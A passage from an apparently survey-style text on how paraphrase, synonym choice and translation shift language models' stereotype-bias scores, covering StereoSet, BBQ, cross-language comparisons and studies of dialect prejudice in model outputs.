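In the math example, the share for "good at math" is 0.527 after "Boys" and 0.490 after "Girls". The score is the mutual information between group and trait, which measures how much knowing the group helps to predict which of the two traits the model favours. For two groups, it is roughly

mutual information ≈ B² × p × (1 − p) / (8 × ln 2)

where B is the difference of differences and p is the average of the two shares. With B = 0.15 and p = 0.51, this gives 0.001 bits. The maximum is 1, but typical values are tiny. Even shares of 0.45 and 0.55 give only 0.007 bits.

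Mutual information has a fixed scale and can handle more than two groups, but it responds to wording differently from B. It grows with the square of B, so a paraphrase that doubles B roughly quadruples it. It is also never negative, so inconsistent wording can look like a weak bias. For example, if one paraphrase gives B = 0.15 and another gives −0.15, the signed scores average to zero, but the mutual information stays at about 0.001 bits.

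#### How well paraphrases agree

To test how much the choice of paraphrases matters, Stepanova and colleagues took each stereotype with at least four paraphrases and randomly split its paraphrases into two halves. They ranked the stereotypes by strength using each half, then correlated the two rankings. They repeated this 200 times for each model and language. The table gives averages over the nine models. The last two columns use the absolute value of B, taking either the average or the largest value where a stereotype has several comparison groups.

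| Language | Mutual information | Size of B, average over groups | Size of B, largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Russian | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Spanish | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Chinese | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

Stepanova and colleagues call this moderate robustness. A benchmark with only one wording per stereotype should be less robust. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how reliability changes with the length of a test. If two halves of five paraphrases each agree at 0.62, the formula predicts agreement of only about 0.24 between two single paraphrases and about 0.76 between two full sets of ten. These are rough estimates, since the sets vary in size and the formula isn't designed for rankings. But they suggest that one translator's wording is a poor guide to which stereotypes are strongest in a model.

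Stepanova and colleagues also checked whether paraphrases that were less similar to the original changed the mutual information more. They used six measures of similarity, some based on shared words and others on meaning. Nearly all the correlations lay between −0.1 and 0.1, so they conclude that the score is robust to surface wording.

A correlation near zero means that the amount of rewording doesn't predict how much the score changes. The changes could still all be large, and the moderate agreement between halves suggests that many of them are. If so, a translator can't assume that swapping one word is safer than rewriting the sentence.

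### Synonyms in BBQ scenes

Paraphrases change several things at once, so they don't show the effect of synonyms alone. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) separated the types of change by using GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to rewrite BBQ's scenes in five ways: with different prepositions, with synonyms, with active and passive voice swapped, in a more formal style, and in African American English. They kept the questions and answer options the same. For the synonym version, they told the models to change only verbs and adjectives.

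Averaged over the five types of rewording, accuracy barely changed. For Llama-3-8B, it fell by 0.12% relative to the original. But synonyms lowered this model's accuracy by 1.6% and formal style raised it by 1.92%, or about 0.7 and 0.8 percentage points from an original accuracy of 41%. Formal style had a larger effect on ambiguous scenes, where accuracy rose by about 9% relative to the original because the model chose "unknown" more often.

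Accuracy isn't bias, though, and six of the nine models scored between 28% and 34%, about what guessing among three options would give. The most informative results come from Gemma 3 12B, which answered 82% of the original questions correctly. For disambiguated scenes, Chataigner and colleagues define the bias score as

bias score = accuracy when the facts fit the stereotype − accuracy when they contradict it

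Substituting synonyms lowered Gemma's bias score on disability by 0.06, while changing prepositions raised it by 0.02. The 0.06 drop is one of the larger changes among many combinations of category and type of rewording, so it probably overstates the usual effect. Averaged over all categories and types of rewording, no model's bias score moved by more than 0.03.

The score changes are small partly because the original scene stayed in the test whenever no rewritten version passed the automatic checks. The synonym versions were also hard to judge. On a sample about gender identity, two annotators agreed only slightly on which ones were acceptable (kappa of 0.23 for GPT-4o and 0.16 for DeepSeek), compared with 0.79 and 0.75 for formal style. The human annotators had rejected about a third of the synonym versions that passed the automatic checks.

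The instructions to GPT-4o and DeepSeek give "slim" and "skinny" as an example of synonyms, but Edmonds and Hirst use the same pair to illustrate a difference in attitude. In a test of bias about physical appearance, swapping one for the other could change what an item measures.

### Synonyms for the contrast words in StereoSet

The changes are much larger in an experiment that replaced the contrast words themselves. Xu, Xu and colleagues (*BIASEDIT*, 2025) developed a method that reduces bias by altering some of a model's weights. To test whether the improvement extended to words of similar meaning, they replaced the contrast words in StereoSet's gap sentences with synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense.

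They also ran the unaltered models on both versions, which directly tests the synonyms' effect. The table shows the percentage of items in which each unaltered model preferred the stereotyped sentence, first with the original words and then with synonyms (50 is ideal).

| Model | Gender, original → synonyms | Race, original → synonyms | Religion, original → synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | 65.58 → 52.53 | 61.63 → 53.71 | 62.57 → 64.30 |
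| Gemma-2B | 69.25 → 51.79 | 64.21 → 54.39 | 62.39 → 58.89 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.19 → 48.20 | 64.97 → 52.92 | 56.09 → 53.54 |
| Llama3-8B | 72.25 → 45.37 | 65.01 → 58.79 | 60.87 → 58.17 |

Replacing words with synonyms lowered eleven of the twelve bias scores. The average drop was about 20 points for gender, 9 for race and 2 for religion. With the original words, Llama3-8B had the highest gender bias score of the four models and GPT2-medium the lowest. With synonyms, that order reversed completely, and Llama3-8B preferred the anti-stereotyped sentence more often than the stereotyped one.

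Swapping in a few synonyms probably did not remove most of the models' gender bias. A program that picks a synonym without checking the sentence can easily choose one for the wrong sense of the word. For "soft" in "Girls tend to be more soft than boys", it might choose a word for mild weather or flabby muscles. If enough items lose their stereotype, the model's preferences become closer to random and the score moves towards 50. The frequency of the new words also affects the score directly, because each sentence contains a different new word.

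Random preferences would explain scores near 50, but they don't easily explain Llama3-8B's 45.37. Perhaps the synonyms for stereotyped traits were rarer than those for anti-stereotyped traits. We would need the individual items to check this.

Using synonyms also changes whether Xu and colleagues' method appears to work. On the original gender items, their edit moved Mistral-7B's score from 70.19 to 46.24, much closer to 50. On the synonym version, it moved the score from 48.20 to 58.17, further from 50. Xu and colleagues conclude that their method generally works for similar words too, which is true for most of the other comparisons.

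Some of these figures may contain copying errors. The value 58.17 appears three times in the synonym results, and Llama3-8B's scores after the edit are within 0.01 of its scores on the original test. But gender scores drop sharply in all four models, so one or two wrong entries would not remove the pattern.

The contrast with BBQ fits what the formulas predict. The BBQ synonyms changed a scene that applies to both people, so much of their effect should be the same for either answer, whereas the StereoSet synonyms changed the only words that distinguish the two sentences. But synonym quality, the models and the scores also differ, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributes.

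### When synonyms make little difference

Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, report much more stable results. Their method compares a fine-tuned model, meaning one with additional training, with the original model it came from. It asks whether the extra training moved a group closer to negative sentences:

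1. Each model converts neutral sentences about a group, such as "Women go to the park", into vectors. It does the same for 100 positive and 100 negative sentences that don't mention the group.
2. Fine-tuning can rearrange the vectors, so the tester describes each sentence by its cosine similarity to 1,000 fixed reference sentences. This gives lists of numbers that are comparable between the two models.
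3. For each model, the tester calculates how much closer the group's sentences lie to the positive sentences than to the negative ones.
4. The tester subtracts the original model's result from the fine-tuned model's result. A negative difference means that the group has moved towards the negative sentences.

Jeliński and colleagues then tested how well this difference identified cases where a separate benchmark showed increased bias. They measured this with the AUC, the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen case with increased bias above a randomly chosen case without it. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

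Jeliński and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.892 for Llama 3.1 8B with the original sentences. Replacing key words in the positive and negative sentences with three different sets of synonyms gave 0.902, 0.882 and 0.818. Three sets of synonyms for the sentences about groups gave 0.898, 0.894 and 0.900. They conclude that the method isn't sensitive to surface wording. That holds for the sentences about groups, but the drop to 0.818 is not trivial, because it raises the chance of ranking a pair wrongly from about 11% to 18%.

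Comparing a model with its earlier version probably helps cancel the effect of word choice, because both are tested on the same words. Suppose a group scores 0.30 in the original model and 0.10 in the fine-tuned one, a shift of −0.20. If a new set of synonyms lowers both scores by 0.05, they become 0.25 and 0.05, and the shift is still −0.20. This effect would not cancel if fine-tuning had changed how the model represents those words.

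Other features of the experiment also help keep the scores stable. Each score averages over many sentences, so a single awkward synonym has little influence. The AUC depends only on the order of the shifts, so it would stay the same even if new words doubled every shift. The shifts were also large. Averaged over groups, they were 0.270 after fine-tuning on harmless data and −0.112 after fine-tuning on a mixture with harmful data, and repeated training with the same data changed these averages very little. Rewording could more easily obscure a subtler change in bias.

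Unlike most translated benchmarks, the method also tests only whether a model has changed from its original version, and both versions could be biased. A tester who wants to know whether a French model is biased against the police would still have to choose between "flic" and "policier", without an earlier version to cancel out the effect of that choice.

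## Whether a gap between languages exceeds the effect of rewording

Researchers who compare bias across languages often translate an English benchmark, score models on both versions and treat the gap as a difference in bias. Öztürk, Nedelchev and colleagues (2023), in *How Different Is Stereotypical Bias Across Languages?*, did this with more than 4,000 StereoSet items in German, French, Spanish and Turkish. They concluded that English models are the most biased and that the dataset's stereotypes are least present in Turkish models. But they did not measure how much rewording the English items would change the English scores, so differences in wording may explain some of the gap.

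A year later, in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) tested how consistently models answered questions about topics such as euthanasia when the questions were paraphrased and when they were translated. Large models were fairly consistent in both cases. Kumar applied the same idea to stereotype scores.

### Kumar's protocol

Kumar tested ten open models with 7 to 11 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, in English, French, Spanish, Chinese, Korean, Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. The test used the 362 English items, Google translations and 0-to-1 score described earlier. A score above 0.5 means the model prefers the stereotyped version.

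Each translation is compared only with its own English original:

d = score of the translated item − score of the English item

Subtracting each English item's score from its translation's score removes the large differences between items. Suppose two English items score 0.70 and 0.40, and their translations score 0.66 and 0.38 (made-up numbers). The changes are −0.04 and −0.02, which average −0.03.

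To see how large a change appears when the language stays the same, Kumar had Google Translate turn every English item into German, Finnish and Japanese and back again. These round trips produced three reworded versions. Claude Opus 5.5 also rewrote 100 of the items, 92 of them usable, with instructions to keep the contrast words. The noise floor of a model comes from the round trips:

noise floor = (|mean d via German| + |mean d via Finnish| + |mean d via Japanese|) / 3

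The typical value was 0.008. Because the formula uses absolute values, it gives a positive number even when rewording has no overall direction. If d has a standard deviation of σ across n items, chance alone produces an average distance from zero of

σ × √(2 / (π × n))

With σ = 0.20 and n = 360, this is also 0.008. *From Language to Country to Valence* (Sun, 2026) describes the same property in a different score. A model that picks at random between two answers ten times gets an average imbalance of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

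Wording can have a sizeable effect on individual items even when the noise floor is low. The changes varied between items almost as much under rewording (standard deviation 0.20) as under translation (0.21), but the rises and falls in the reworded English mostly cancelled out.

Kumar uses a sign-flip test to decide whether a drop is larger than chance would produce. If language made no difference, an item's score should be as likely to rise by a given amount as to fall by it. The test gives every d a random sign, recalculates the average and repeats this 20,000 times. The p-value is the share of repetitions whose average is at least as far from zero as the real one. For example, if there were three items and each fell by 0.10, two of the eight sign combinations would give an average as far from zero as the real one, so p would be 0.25. Kumar ran the test for all 70 combinations of model and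 language and corrected for the number of tests.

The test raised no false alarms in 34,800 comparisons without an added shift. A test too insensitive to detect any gap would also raise none, so Kumar added shifts of known size to the reworded English scores. The test detected a shift of 0.06 in 94% of runs, 0.04 in 70% and 0.02 in 19%. The appendix describes the shifts as additions to the log-odds, which would make the changes in score about four times smaller, but the detection rates fit better if the shifts are in the score itself. Kumar estimates that reliably detecting a gap of 0.02 would take about 850 items per language.

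For comparison, Kumar also added a sentence stating that common stereotypes are true before each English item. This raised the average score by only 0.013.

### How far the scores fell

The average English score was 0.536, and the models preferred the stereotyped version of 63% of the items. The average score was lower than in English for all 70 combinations of model and language. These results are not independent, because all ten models were tested on the same translations, and one poor word choice in Hindi could affect every model's score. Kumar therefore also averaged each item's change across the models, subtracted the item's average change under rewording, and tested the result across items.

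The table shows both analyses. "Faithful" translations are those that Claude judged to have fully preserved the contrast.

| Language | Average drop below English | Models with a significant drop (of 10) | Drop beyond rewording (95% range) | Drop beyond rewording, faithful translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.007 | 0 | 0.006 (−0.009 to 0.021) | 0.001 |
| French | 0.017 | 1 | 0.016 (0.000 to 0.032) | 0.004 |
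| Chinese | 0.019 | 3 | 0.018 (0.001 to 0.036) | 0.011 |
| Arabic | 0.020 | 5 | 0.018 (0.003 to 0.034) | 0.008 |
| Korean | 0.026 | 5 | 0.025 (0.008 to 0.041) | 0.022 |
| Swahili | 0.029 | 6 | 0.028 (0.010 to 0.046) | 0.015 |
| Hindi | 0.030 | 8 | 0.029 (0.015 to 0.043) | 0.028 |

Scores in Hindi, Swahili and Korean fell clearly more than rewording would explain. The results for Arabic, Chinese and French are borderline, and Spanish shows no detectable drop. Subtracting the effect of rewording barely changes the figures, because rewording hardly changed the English average.

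A stricter test compares the absolute gap between languages with the absolute noise floor, so that chance inflates both. Only Hindi and Swahili clearly pass. For Korean, the gap exceeds the floor by 0.018, but the 95% range is −0.003 to 0.033, which includes zero. The significant drops for single models are probably overestimated on average, because when a test misses many small shifts, the ones it detects tend to be overestimates.

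Most of the drop comes from StereoSet, where scores fell by 0.027. They fell by 0.011 on the BBQ items and 0.026 on Kumar's own items, but both ranges include zero. One possible cause was StereoSet's placeholder "BLANK", which Google often translated as a word for "empty". Öztürk and colleagues had avoided this by telling their translation system not to translate the placeholder. When Kumar scored the completed sentences without the placeholder, all 70 averages were still lower than in English.

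Poor translation explains only a small part of the drop. Scores fell by 0.033 on imperfect translations and by 0.018 on faithful ones. But imperfect translations are a minority, so removing them reduces the overall drop beyond the effect of rewording only from 0.020 to 0.018. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024) also found that translation quality was not the main reason for models' inconsistency across languages, although it measured performance on other tasks rather than bias.

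When only the faithful translations are counted, Hindi is the only single language whose drop remains statistically significant. Korean's drop stays about the same size, but with 197 items left, it could be due to chance. Faithful translations can still differ from the English in register, so this check doesn't rule out an effect of near-synonyms.

### Whether item scores carry over

Carry-over is how well a model's score on an item predicts its score on the reworded or translated version. It reveals when a model prefers the stereotype in entirely different items in two languages, even if its average scores are the same.

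Kumar found a correlation of 0.48 between scores on English items and on their round-trip rewordings, but only 0.23 between scores on English items and on their translations. Squaring these correlations shows that English scores account for about 23% of the variation in reworded scores and 5% of the variation in translated ones. The correlation was only slightly higher for faithful translations, at 0.27. Correlations with English ranged from 0.13 for Korean to 0.32 for French.

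Kumar also reports the slope of the line that best predicts the new score from the English one, which was 0.66 after round-trip rewording and 0.26 after translation. The slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the new scores' spread to the English scores' spread. That ratio was 1.37 for rewording and 1.13 for translation, so the slopes differ more than the correlations do.

A simpler measure is how often a model prefers the same version of an item before and after the change. The model preferred the same version for 65% to 74% of reworded items, depending on the round trip, and for 54% to 63% of translated items, depending on the language. If the choices before and after the change were independent, they would agree 50% to 53% of the time.

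In one of Kumar's items, an elderly woman setting up a smartphone either needs constant help or manages by herself. Aya-23-8B scored 0.83 in English, 0.88 in Chinese and 0.32 in Spanish. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 0.72 in Spanish, in line with the stereotype, but 0.41 in Swahili, which goes against it.

Translation weakened some of the models' preferences and reversed others. Scores lay on average 0.12 from the neutral value of 0.5 in English and 0.11 to 0.16 from it in the other languages, except Hindi, where longer sentences dilute the score. Of the scores above 0.55 in English, 23% fell below 0.45 after translation, which indicates a preference for the counter-stereotype, and another 32% fell between 0.45 and 0.55. After rewording, the shares were 15% and 16%.

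This makes the lower averages hard to interpret as lower bias. A model could get the same average in Hindi by having fewer stereotypes or by having equally strong ones about other things. Kumar's score also ignores BBQ's "unknown" answers. The models rated "unknown" above both group answers for 4% of the English items and 6% to 21% of the translated ones, so in this respect they moved towards the correct answer.

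Even when a question has one right answer, results normally carry over only partly between languages. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, compared how hard about 100 models found the same items in different languages. The difficulty rankings correlated across languages at about 0.50 for a mathematics test and 0.52 for a general knowledge test. These figures pool results from many models, so they are more stable than one model's score and not directly comparable with Kumar's 0.23.

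### The rewordings that kept the contrast words

Weak carry-over could also mean that scores in the other languages are unreliable. To test this, Kumar had another model, Aya-Expanse-32B, reword the Hindi and Spanish translations, each within its own language. Scores on the original and reworded items correlated at 0.84 in Hindi and 0.82 in Spanish. This suggests that a Hindi score is quite stable and that carry-over fails only when the language changes.

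But the rewordings did not change the most important words, those that distinguished the stereotyped text from the counter-stereotyped text. Kumar told the model to keep all of these words, and an automatic check rejected any rewording that did not. Only 247 of 774 attempts passed, and 230 were usable. Even in these, 41% of the text fields were identical to the original.

Suppose a French item contrasts "Le policier était violent" with "Le policier était doux". A rewording that passed the check could replace "policier" with "agent" but not "violent" with "brutal", because only "policier" appears in both sentences. In the formulas for sentence pairs, much of the effect of a shared word cancels, while a new contrast word enters the score directly. Translation replaces all the words, including the contrast words. The correlations of 0.84 and 0.82 therefore don't show that a score would stay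 about the same if the translator chose a different near-synonym for "violent".

Most of the usable items came from BBQ, whose contrast words are labels or names for people. The slope for BBQ was 0.86 in Hindi and 0.83 in Spanish. For the StereoSet items, where the contrast is usually a trait, the slope was 0.63 in both languages.

Claude's English rewrites have the same limitation. The machine round trips could replace contrast words, but nobody controlled which ones changed or whether the new word was a near-synonym, a mistake or the original word again. The two methods can still be compared on the 92 items that have both:

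| Rewording of the English item | Contrast words | Fields left unchanged | Slope | Same preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's rewrite | Kept | 0% | 0.80 | 85% |
| Round trip via German | Could change | 28% | 0.72 | 72% |
| Round trip via Finnish | Could change | 18% | 0.79 | 71% |
| Round trip via Japanese | Could change | 9% | 0.39 | 64% |

Claude's rewording preserved more of the models' preferences than the German round trip, even though Claude changed every field and the round trip left over a quarter of them unchanged. The fixed contrast words are a likely reason, although the round trips probably also introduced more errors. The Japanese round trip kept the same preference in 64% of cases, close to the 63% for translation into Spanish on the full set, so translating an item out of English and back can change the models' preferences nearly as often as translating it into Spanish.

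The earlier results for new trait words within one language also suggest that rewording can change bias scores as much as translation does. The data of Stepanova and colleagues imply a correlation of about 0.24 between two single paraphrases, almost the same as Kumar's 0.23 between languages, although the scores differ and the match may be a coincidence. Synonyms in Xu and colleagues' gender items lowered the share of stereotyped preferences by about 20 percentage points, while the largest fall after translation in Kumar's data was 12 points, from 63% in English to 51% in Swahili. Xu and colleagues' synonyms were automatic, and carefully chosen near-synonyms would probably have a smaller effect.

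### The explanations that remain

Models may have learned different associations in each language. Hindi and English texts come from different societies, and a stereotype common in one may be rare in the other. Nie and colleagues raise this possibility for their own translated benchmark, since its items describe stereotypes from English-speaking regions. Results differ when items are written locally rather than translated. Sun tested six models on 12,000 Reddit posts written in English, Spanish, French and German, and English had the lowest average score for every model. But the posts differ between languages, and the score measures only how one-sided a model's choices are, whether or not they fit the stereotype.

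Some evidence from inside the models also fits this explanation. In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) separated a model's internal activity into individual features. They switched off features linked to stereotypes, one at a time, and measured how bias scores changed in English, Spanish and Dutch. Only 6% to 18% of the features had similar effects across the languages. But the wording of the test sentences also differs between languages, so these results can't fully separate the effects of a model's associations from those of word choice.

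Alternatively, all the models may be sensitive to the same details of wording. If a translator picks a rare or colloquial word for a stereotyped trait, every model is likely to give it a lower probability. Kumar found that the models broadly agreed on which items changed and in which direction, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.50 between pairs of models. The changes are therefore unlikely to be random noise specific to each model. But because all the models were tested on the same translation, their agreement could come from either shared associations or a shared sensitivity to an odd word.

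Length and word frequency explain little of the change in item scores, and adjusting for them hardly affects how well the models agree. Wording can also matter through connotation, register and competing senses, which are harder to measure and aren't included in Kumar's adjustment.

The models' weaker command of other languages could also explain the drop. In every language other than English, they were worse at telling the two sensible continuations from the unrelated one. But when Kumar kept only the items on which they did this well, the drop did not change significantly. Poor comprehension, at least in the form of gross misunderstandings, is therefore unlikely to explain most of the drop.

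### What would tell associations and wording apart

The missing experiment would test the same models on several Hindi versions of each item that differ only in the contrast words. Native speakers would confirm that each word is an acceptable translation. If scores on these versions correlated at around 0.8 with one another but only at 0.2 with English, the difference would come from something more stable than a translator's choice of words. If they correlated at only 0.2 or 0.3 with one another, a low correlation with English would be expected.

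In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), Levy Yeyati and colleagues ran a similar check on the Political Compass, a 62-statement political questionnaire, and found that changing the translator made little difference to most of their conclusions. They gave five models the official Spanish and French versions, then fresh translations by DeepL. The wording of 55 Spanish statements differed, but the models' answers to the two Spanish versions correlated at 0.95, and the French result was almost the same. Of the 13 shifts between languages that had been robust with the official versions, 12 remained robust with the DeepL translations.

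Some gaps between languages were smaller than the effect of rewording. GPT-3.5 scored 2.1 points further to the economic right in Spanish than in English, on a scale from −10 to 10, but the gap disappeared when Levy Yeyati and colleagues reworded both questionnaires. The high correlations for agreement ratings may also not apply to stereotype scores. A slightly unusual word may not change how strongly a model agrees with a whole statement, but it directly affects a probability score.

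Other comparisons of two translations into one language show larger differences. *KoBBQ* (2023) reports that the same BBQ items produce different bias scores in manual and machine translations into Korean. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested the accuracy of 25 models on the same items translated by people and by a language model (*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*). The models scored higher on the language model's version in all 23 comparisons. On a Vietnamese test of whether one sentence follows from another, using that version reduced the gap to English from 14.4 to 5.0 points, so nearly two thirds of the gap depended on which translation was used.

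Averaging would provide a second way to separate the explanations. If a model had exactly the same associations in two languages and wording were the only source of error, the expected correlation between them would be

√(reliability in language 1 × reliability in language 2)

where reliability is the correlation between two independent wordings in the same language. With a reliability of 0.24 in both, the expected correlation is 0.24, so wording alone could account for Kumar's result. With 0.48, the figure from the English round trips, it would be 0.48, and wording could not account for all of the loss. The round trips probably overstate reliability because they often restore the original words.

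Averaging ten wordings of each item in each language would raise a reliability of 0.24 to the 0.76 estimated earlier, and would also raise the expected correlation between the languages. If the correlation still stayed near 0.23, different associations in the two languages would be the better explanation.

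## Whether a difference between near-synonyms is an artefact or a bias

Suppose native speakers accept both "flic" and "policier" as translations of "cop", and a model reliably shows more bias against the police with "flic". Further measurements alone can't settle whether this difference is an artefact, because the answer depends on what a bias score is meant to measure. One argument would treat all such differences as artefacts:

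1. A bias score should depend on the group and the attribute, not on the words that name them.
2. "Cop" and "police officer" name the same group.
3. The score changes when one replaces the other.
4. So the change is not bias.

The experiments described so far support step 3 for many other pairs of words. Steps 1 and 2 are open to dispute. Even if both are true, the argument shows only that at least one of the two scores reflects something besides bias, not that "police officer" gives the correct score.

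### Why the words shouldn't matter

Measurement theory supports Step 1. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) distinguish a construct, which nobody can observe directly, from the method a researcher uses to measure it. Socioeconomic status is a construct, and income is one way to measure it, though it underestimates the status of a wealthy artist who earns little. Bias against the police is also a construct, and the word "cop" is only part of a method for measuring it.

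A method should be reliable, meaning similar inputs give similar results, and valid, meaning it measures the intended construct. A method lacks discriminant validity, one aspect of validity, if its results partly capture a different construct. In an example that Jacobs and Wallach discuss, a US healthcare model was supposed to identify the patients with the greatest needs but predicted the cost of their care instead. Black patients had less access to care, so their past costs did not reflect their needs, and they made up only 18% of the patients selected. A bias score that mostly reflects how informal the wording is would have the same kind of fault.

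If informal near-synonyms raise the score for some items and lower it for others, the score is unreliable, and averaging over several words helps. If informal words nearly always lower the score, averaging over more of them gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Similarly, the average of many ruler readings approaches a person's true height, but the average of many self-reported heights on dating sites is still too high, because people exaggerate.

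Bommasani and Liang (2024), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, define social bias without referring to particular words. They compare the observed associations between a concept and several groups with the associations that would count as unbiased. For two groups, if equal associations count as unbiased, their score is

bias = |a₁ − a₂| / (a₁ + a₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are the strengths of the two associations. With made-up values of 0.30 and 0.20, the score is 0.20. Words come in only when the researcher chooses lists to estimate a₁ and a₂. Bommasani and Liang report that their own measures stayed quite stable when they varied the lists, but they concede that the effect of rare words is not well understood. Colloquial near-synonyms are often rare in written text.

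### Whether the words name the same group

The difference in register between "cop" and "police officer" partly reflects who uses each term. Someone who has just been arrested may say "cop" where a press officer says "police officer". Texts that use "cop" may therefore describe the police from a more hostile viewpoint, and a model trained on them may learn more negative associations for "cop".

This weakens step 1, because if hostile writers prefer "cop", a test that uses only "police officer" could miss some of the hostility a model has learned. It doesn't refute step 2, since both speakers are talking about the same officers.

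For other pairs, step 2 is false. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in Language Models* that Su Lin Blodgett and co-authors criticised common bias benchmarks in 2021 for conflating race, culture and nationality, among other faults. When a translation turns "African American" into "African", as in one of Kumar's examples, the score may change because the group has changed.

### When the wording is the object of study

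Step 1 also doesn't account for harm to the people who write to models. A model that responds worse to certain words can harm the people who use them, even when the choice of words doesn't change the meaning. Research on dialect prejudice studies this effect.

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) took 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into Standard American English. For example, "they be feelin too real" became "they feel too real". They put each version into prompts that did not mention race, such as "A person who says '…' tends to be", and compared the probabilities of adjectives that could follow.

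The adjectives that GPT-4 linked most strongly with the dialect were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named African Americans directly, the top adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Hofmann and colleagues also set up hypothetical trials in which a tweet by the defendant was the only evidence. With the matched tweets, models convicted the defendant in 67.6% of cases for the dialect version and 59.1% for the standard one. For defendants described as guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.3% and 24.3% of cases, respectively.

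The four-step argument seems clearly wrong about these differences. It implies that they are artefacts, because the two versions of a tweet have the same meaning. But a defendant who is more likely to be convicted because of their dialect has suffered discrimination, whatever the cause inside the model.

Newer models show similar effects. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5, yes-or-no questions about matched texts in the two varieties. Every model was less likely to judge the writer hireable when the text was in African American English, by 30.5 percentage points on average. Sixteen models were less likely to judge the writer intelligent, and the average drop across all 19 was 17.9 points.

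Training can add to the problem, because developers often use reward models, which score possible answers, to teach a language model what people prefer. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models were on average 4% less accurate at matching human preferences for African American English, and often gave it lower scores. The reward models also steered conversations towards the standard variety, even when the user wrote in the dialect.

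The dialect experiments test how a model treats the person writing the text, whereas an item about a violent cop tests how it treats the person described. They show that models can harm users because of how they write, but not that a lower score for "cop" reflects bias about the police.

### Reporting an effect of register

A defender of the four-step argument could reply that these are effects of register, and that researchers should report them as such and not as bias about a group. This is reasonable for "cop". People of many backgrounds use the word, so giving worse answers to users who write it is a fault in the model, but not bias against police officers.

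The reply that the effect is one of register works less well for African American English, because the wording is closely tied to a group of speakers. Those speakers get the worse outcome whatever the effect is called. So when two near-synonyms produce different scores, whether the difference is a bias depends partly on who uses each one.

The tester's question also matters. In Törnberg's experiment, the largest gap was for professional tone, at 77.4 percentage points. Törnberg argues that this penalty has no linguistic basis, since African American English has its own consistent rules. But that question is about the wording, and a model might also answer "no" for a casual text in Standard English. The gaps in intelligence and hireability are stronger evidence of prejudice, because those questions are about the person.

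### Three causes and how to test for them

A score can depend on associations with the people named, on the register of the words, or on how often the words occur and how the model splits them into tokens. The first two can be separated by comparing two groups in two registers. These association scores are invented, except that the police scores repeat the earlier invented example:

| Group | Informal word | Formal word | Change from formal to informal |
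|---|---|---|---|
| Police | −0.10 ("cop") | −0.02 ("police officer") | −0.08 |
| Doctors | 0.01 ("doc") | 0.05 ("doctor") | −0.04 |
| Police minus doctors | −0.11 | −0.07 | −0.04 |

The police score lower than doctors in both registers, which suggests an association with the group itself. The informal word also lowers the score for doctors, which suggests an effect of register. Switching to "cop" lowers the score by 0.04 more than switching to "doc" does. This extra drop could come from the connotation of "cop", its other meanings or its frequency. A real test would need many groups, since "doc" has its own peculiarities, such as also meaning "document".

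"Cop" and "police officer" both name the police, so an association with the police can explain a difference between their bias scores only if one word identifies the group more clearly or refers to a different part of it.

To test whether word frequency or tokenization explains a difference in scores, a tester could use a change that makes the words less predictable but has no social meaning, such as a random misspelling. If "polcie officer" lowers the score as much as "cop" does, attitudes towards the police aren't needed to explain the drop.

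#### What the dialect experiments found

Hofmann and colleagues ran tests of this kind on GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, but not on the newer models. Their measure is positive when a model links the tested wording more strongly than the standard wording with adjectives from a 1933 study of stereotypes about African Americans.

One test compared "finna" with "fixin to". Both mean "about to" and are non-standard, but "finna" is a feature of African American English and "fixin to" is typical of Southern US dialects. "Finna" scored 0.070 and "fixin to" 0.033, so informality alone doesn't explain the score for "finna". The evidence is limited because RoBERTa provided only a fifth of the measurements for "finna" but accounts for about two thirds of its average, and the score for T5 was not significantly above zero.

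They also compared whole dialects, using versions of the same stories. African American English scored 0.029, Appalachian English 0.015 and Indian English 0.006, which was not significantly different from zero. This suggests that the models don't attach these stereotypes to every non-standard variety. However, the adjectives come from stereotypes about African Americans, so the test could miss a different prejudice against speakers of Indian English.

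Hofmann and colleagues tested whether unusual text was enough to produce the effect by randomly inserting, deleting and replacing words and letters in the standard tweets. The altered tweets were harder for all three models to predict than the dialect, but their stereotype score was only 0.048, compared with 0.097 for the dialect. Some of the random changes also happened to resemble the dialect, such as deleting "is". An invented error that isn't part of the dialect, "he am going", scored close to zero. Unpredictable wording therefore explains at most part of the effect.

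Token splitting doesn't seem to be the main cause either. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave nine models reasoning problems in Standard and African American English, split into single characters so that words in both varieties were divided the same way. The accuracy gap between the varieties widened in five models and narrowed in four. The test is limited because the models were still trained on text split in the usual way, and because accuracy doesn't measure prejudice.

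Low probability is weak evidence of prejudice on its own. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that standard continuations were more predictable than dialect ones for six models, even after a text in the dialect. But when the models had to choose between two continuations, Gemma-3 picked the dialect one 63.4% of the time after a dialect text. A sentence benchmark that compares probabilities could therefore suggest a preference that the model doesn't show when it chooses.

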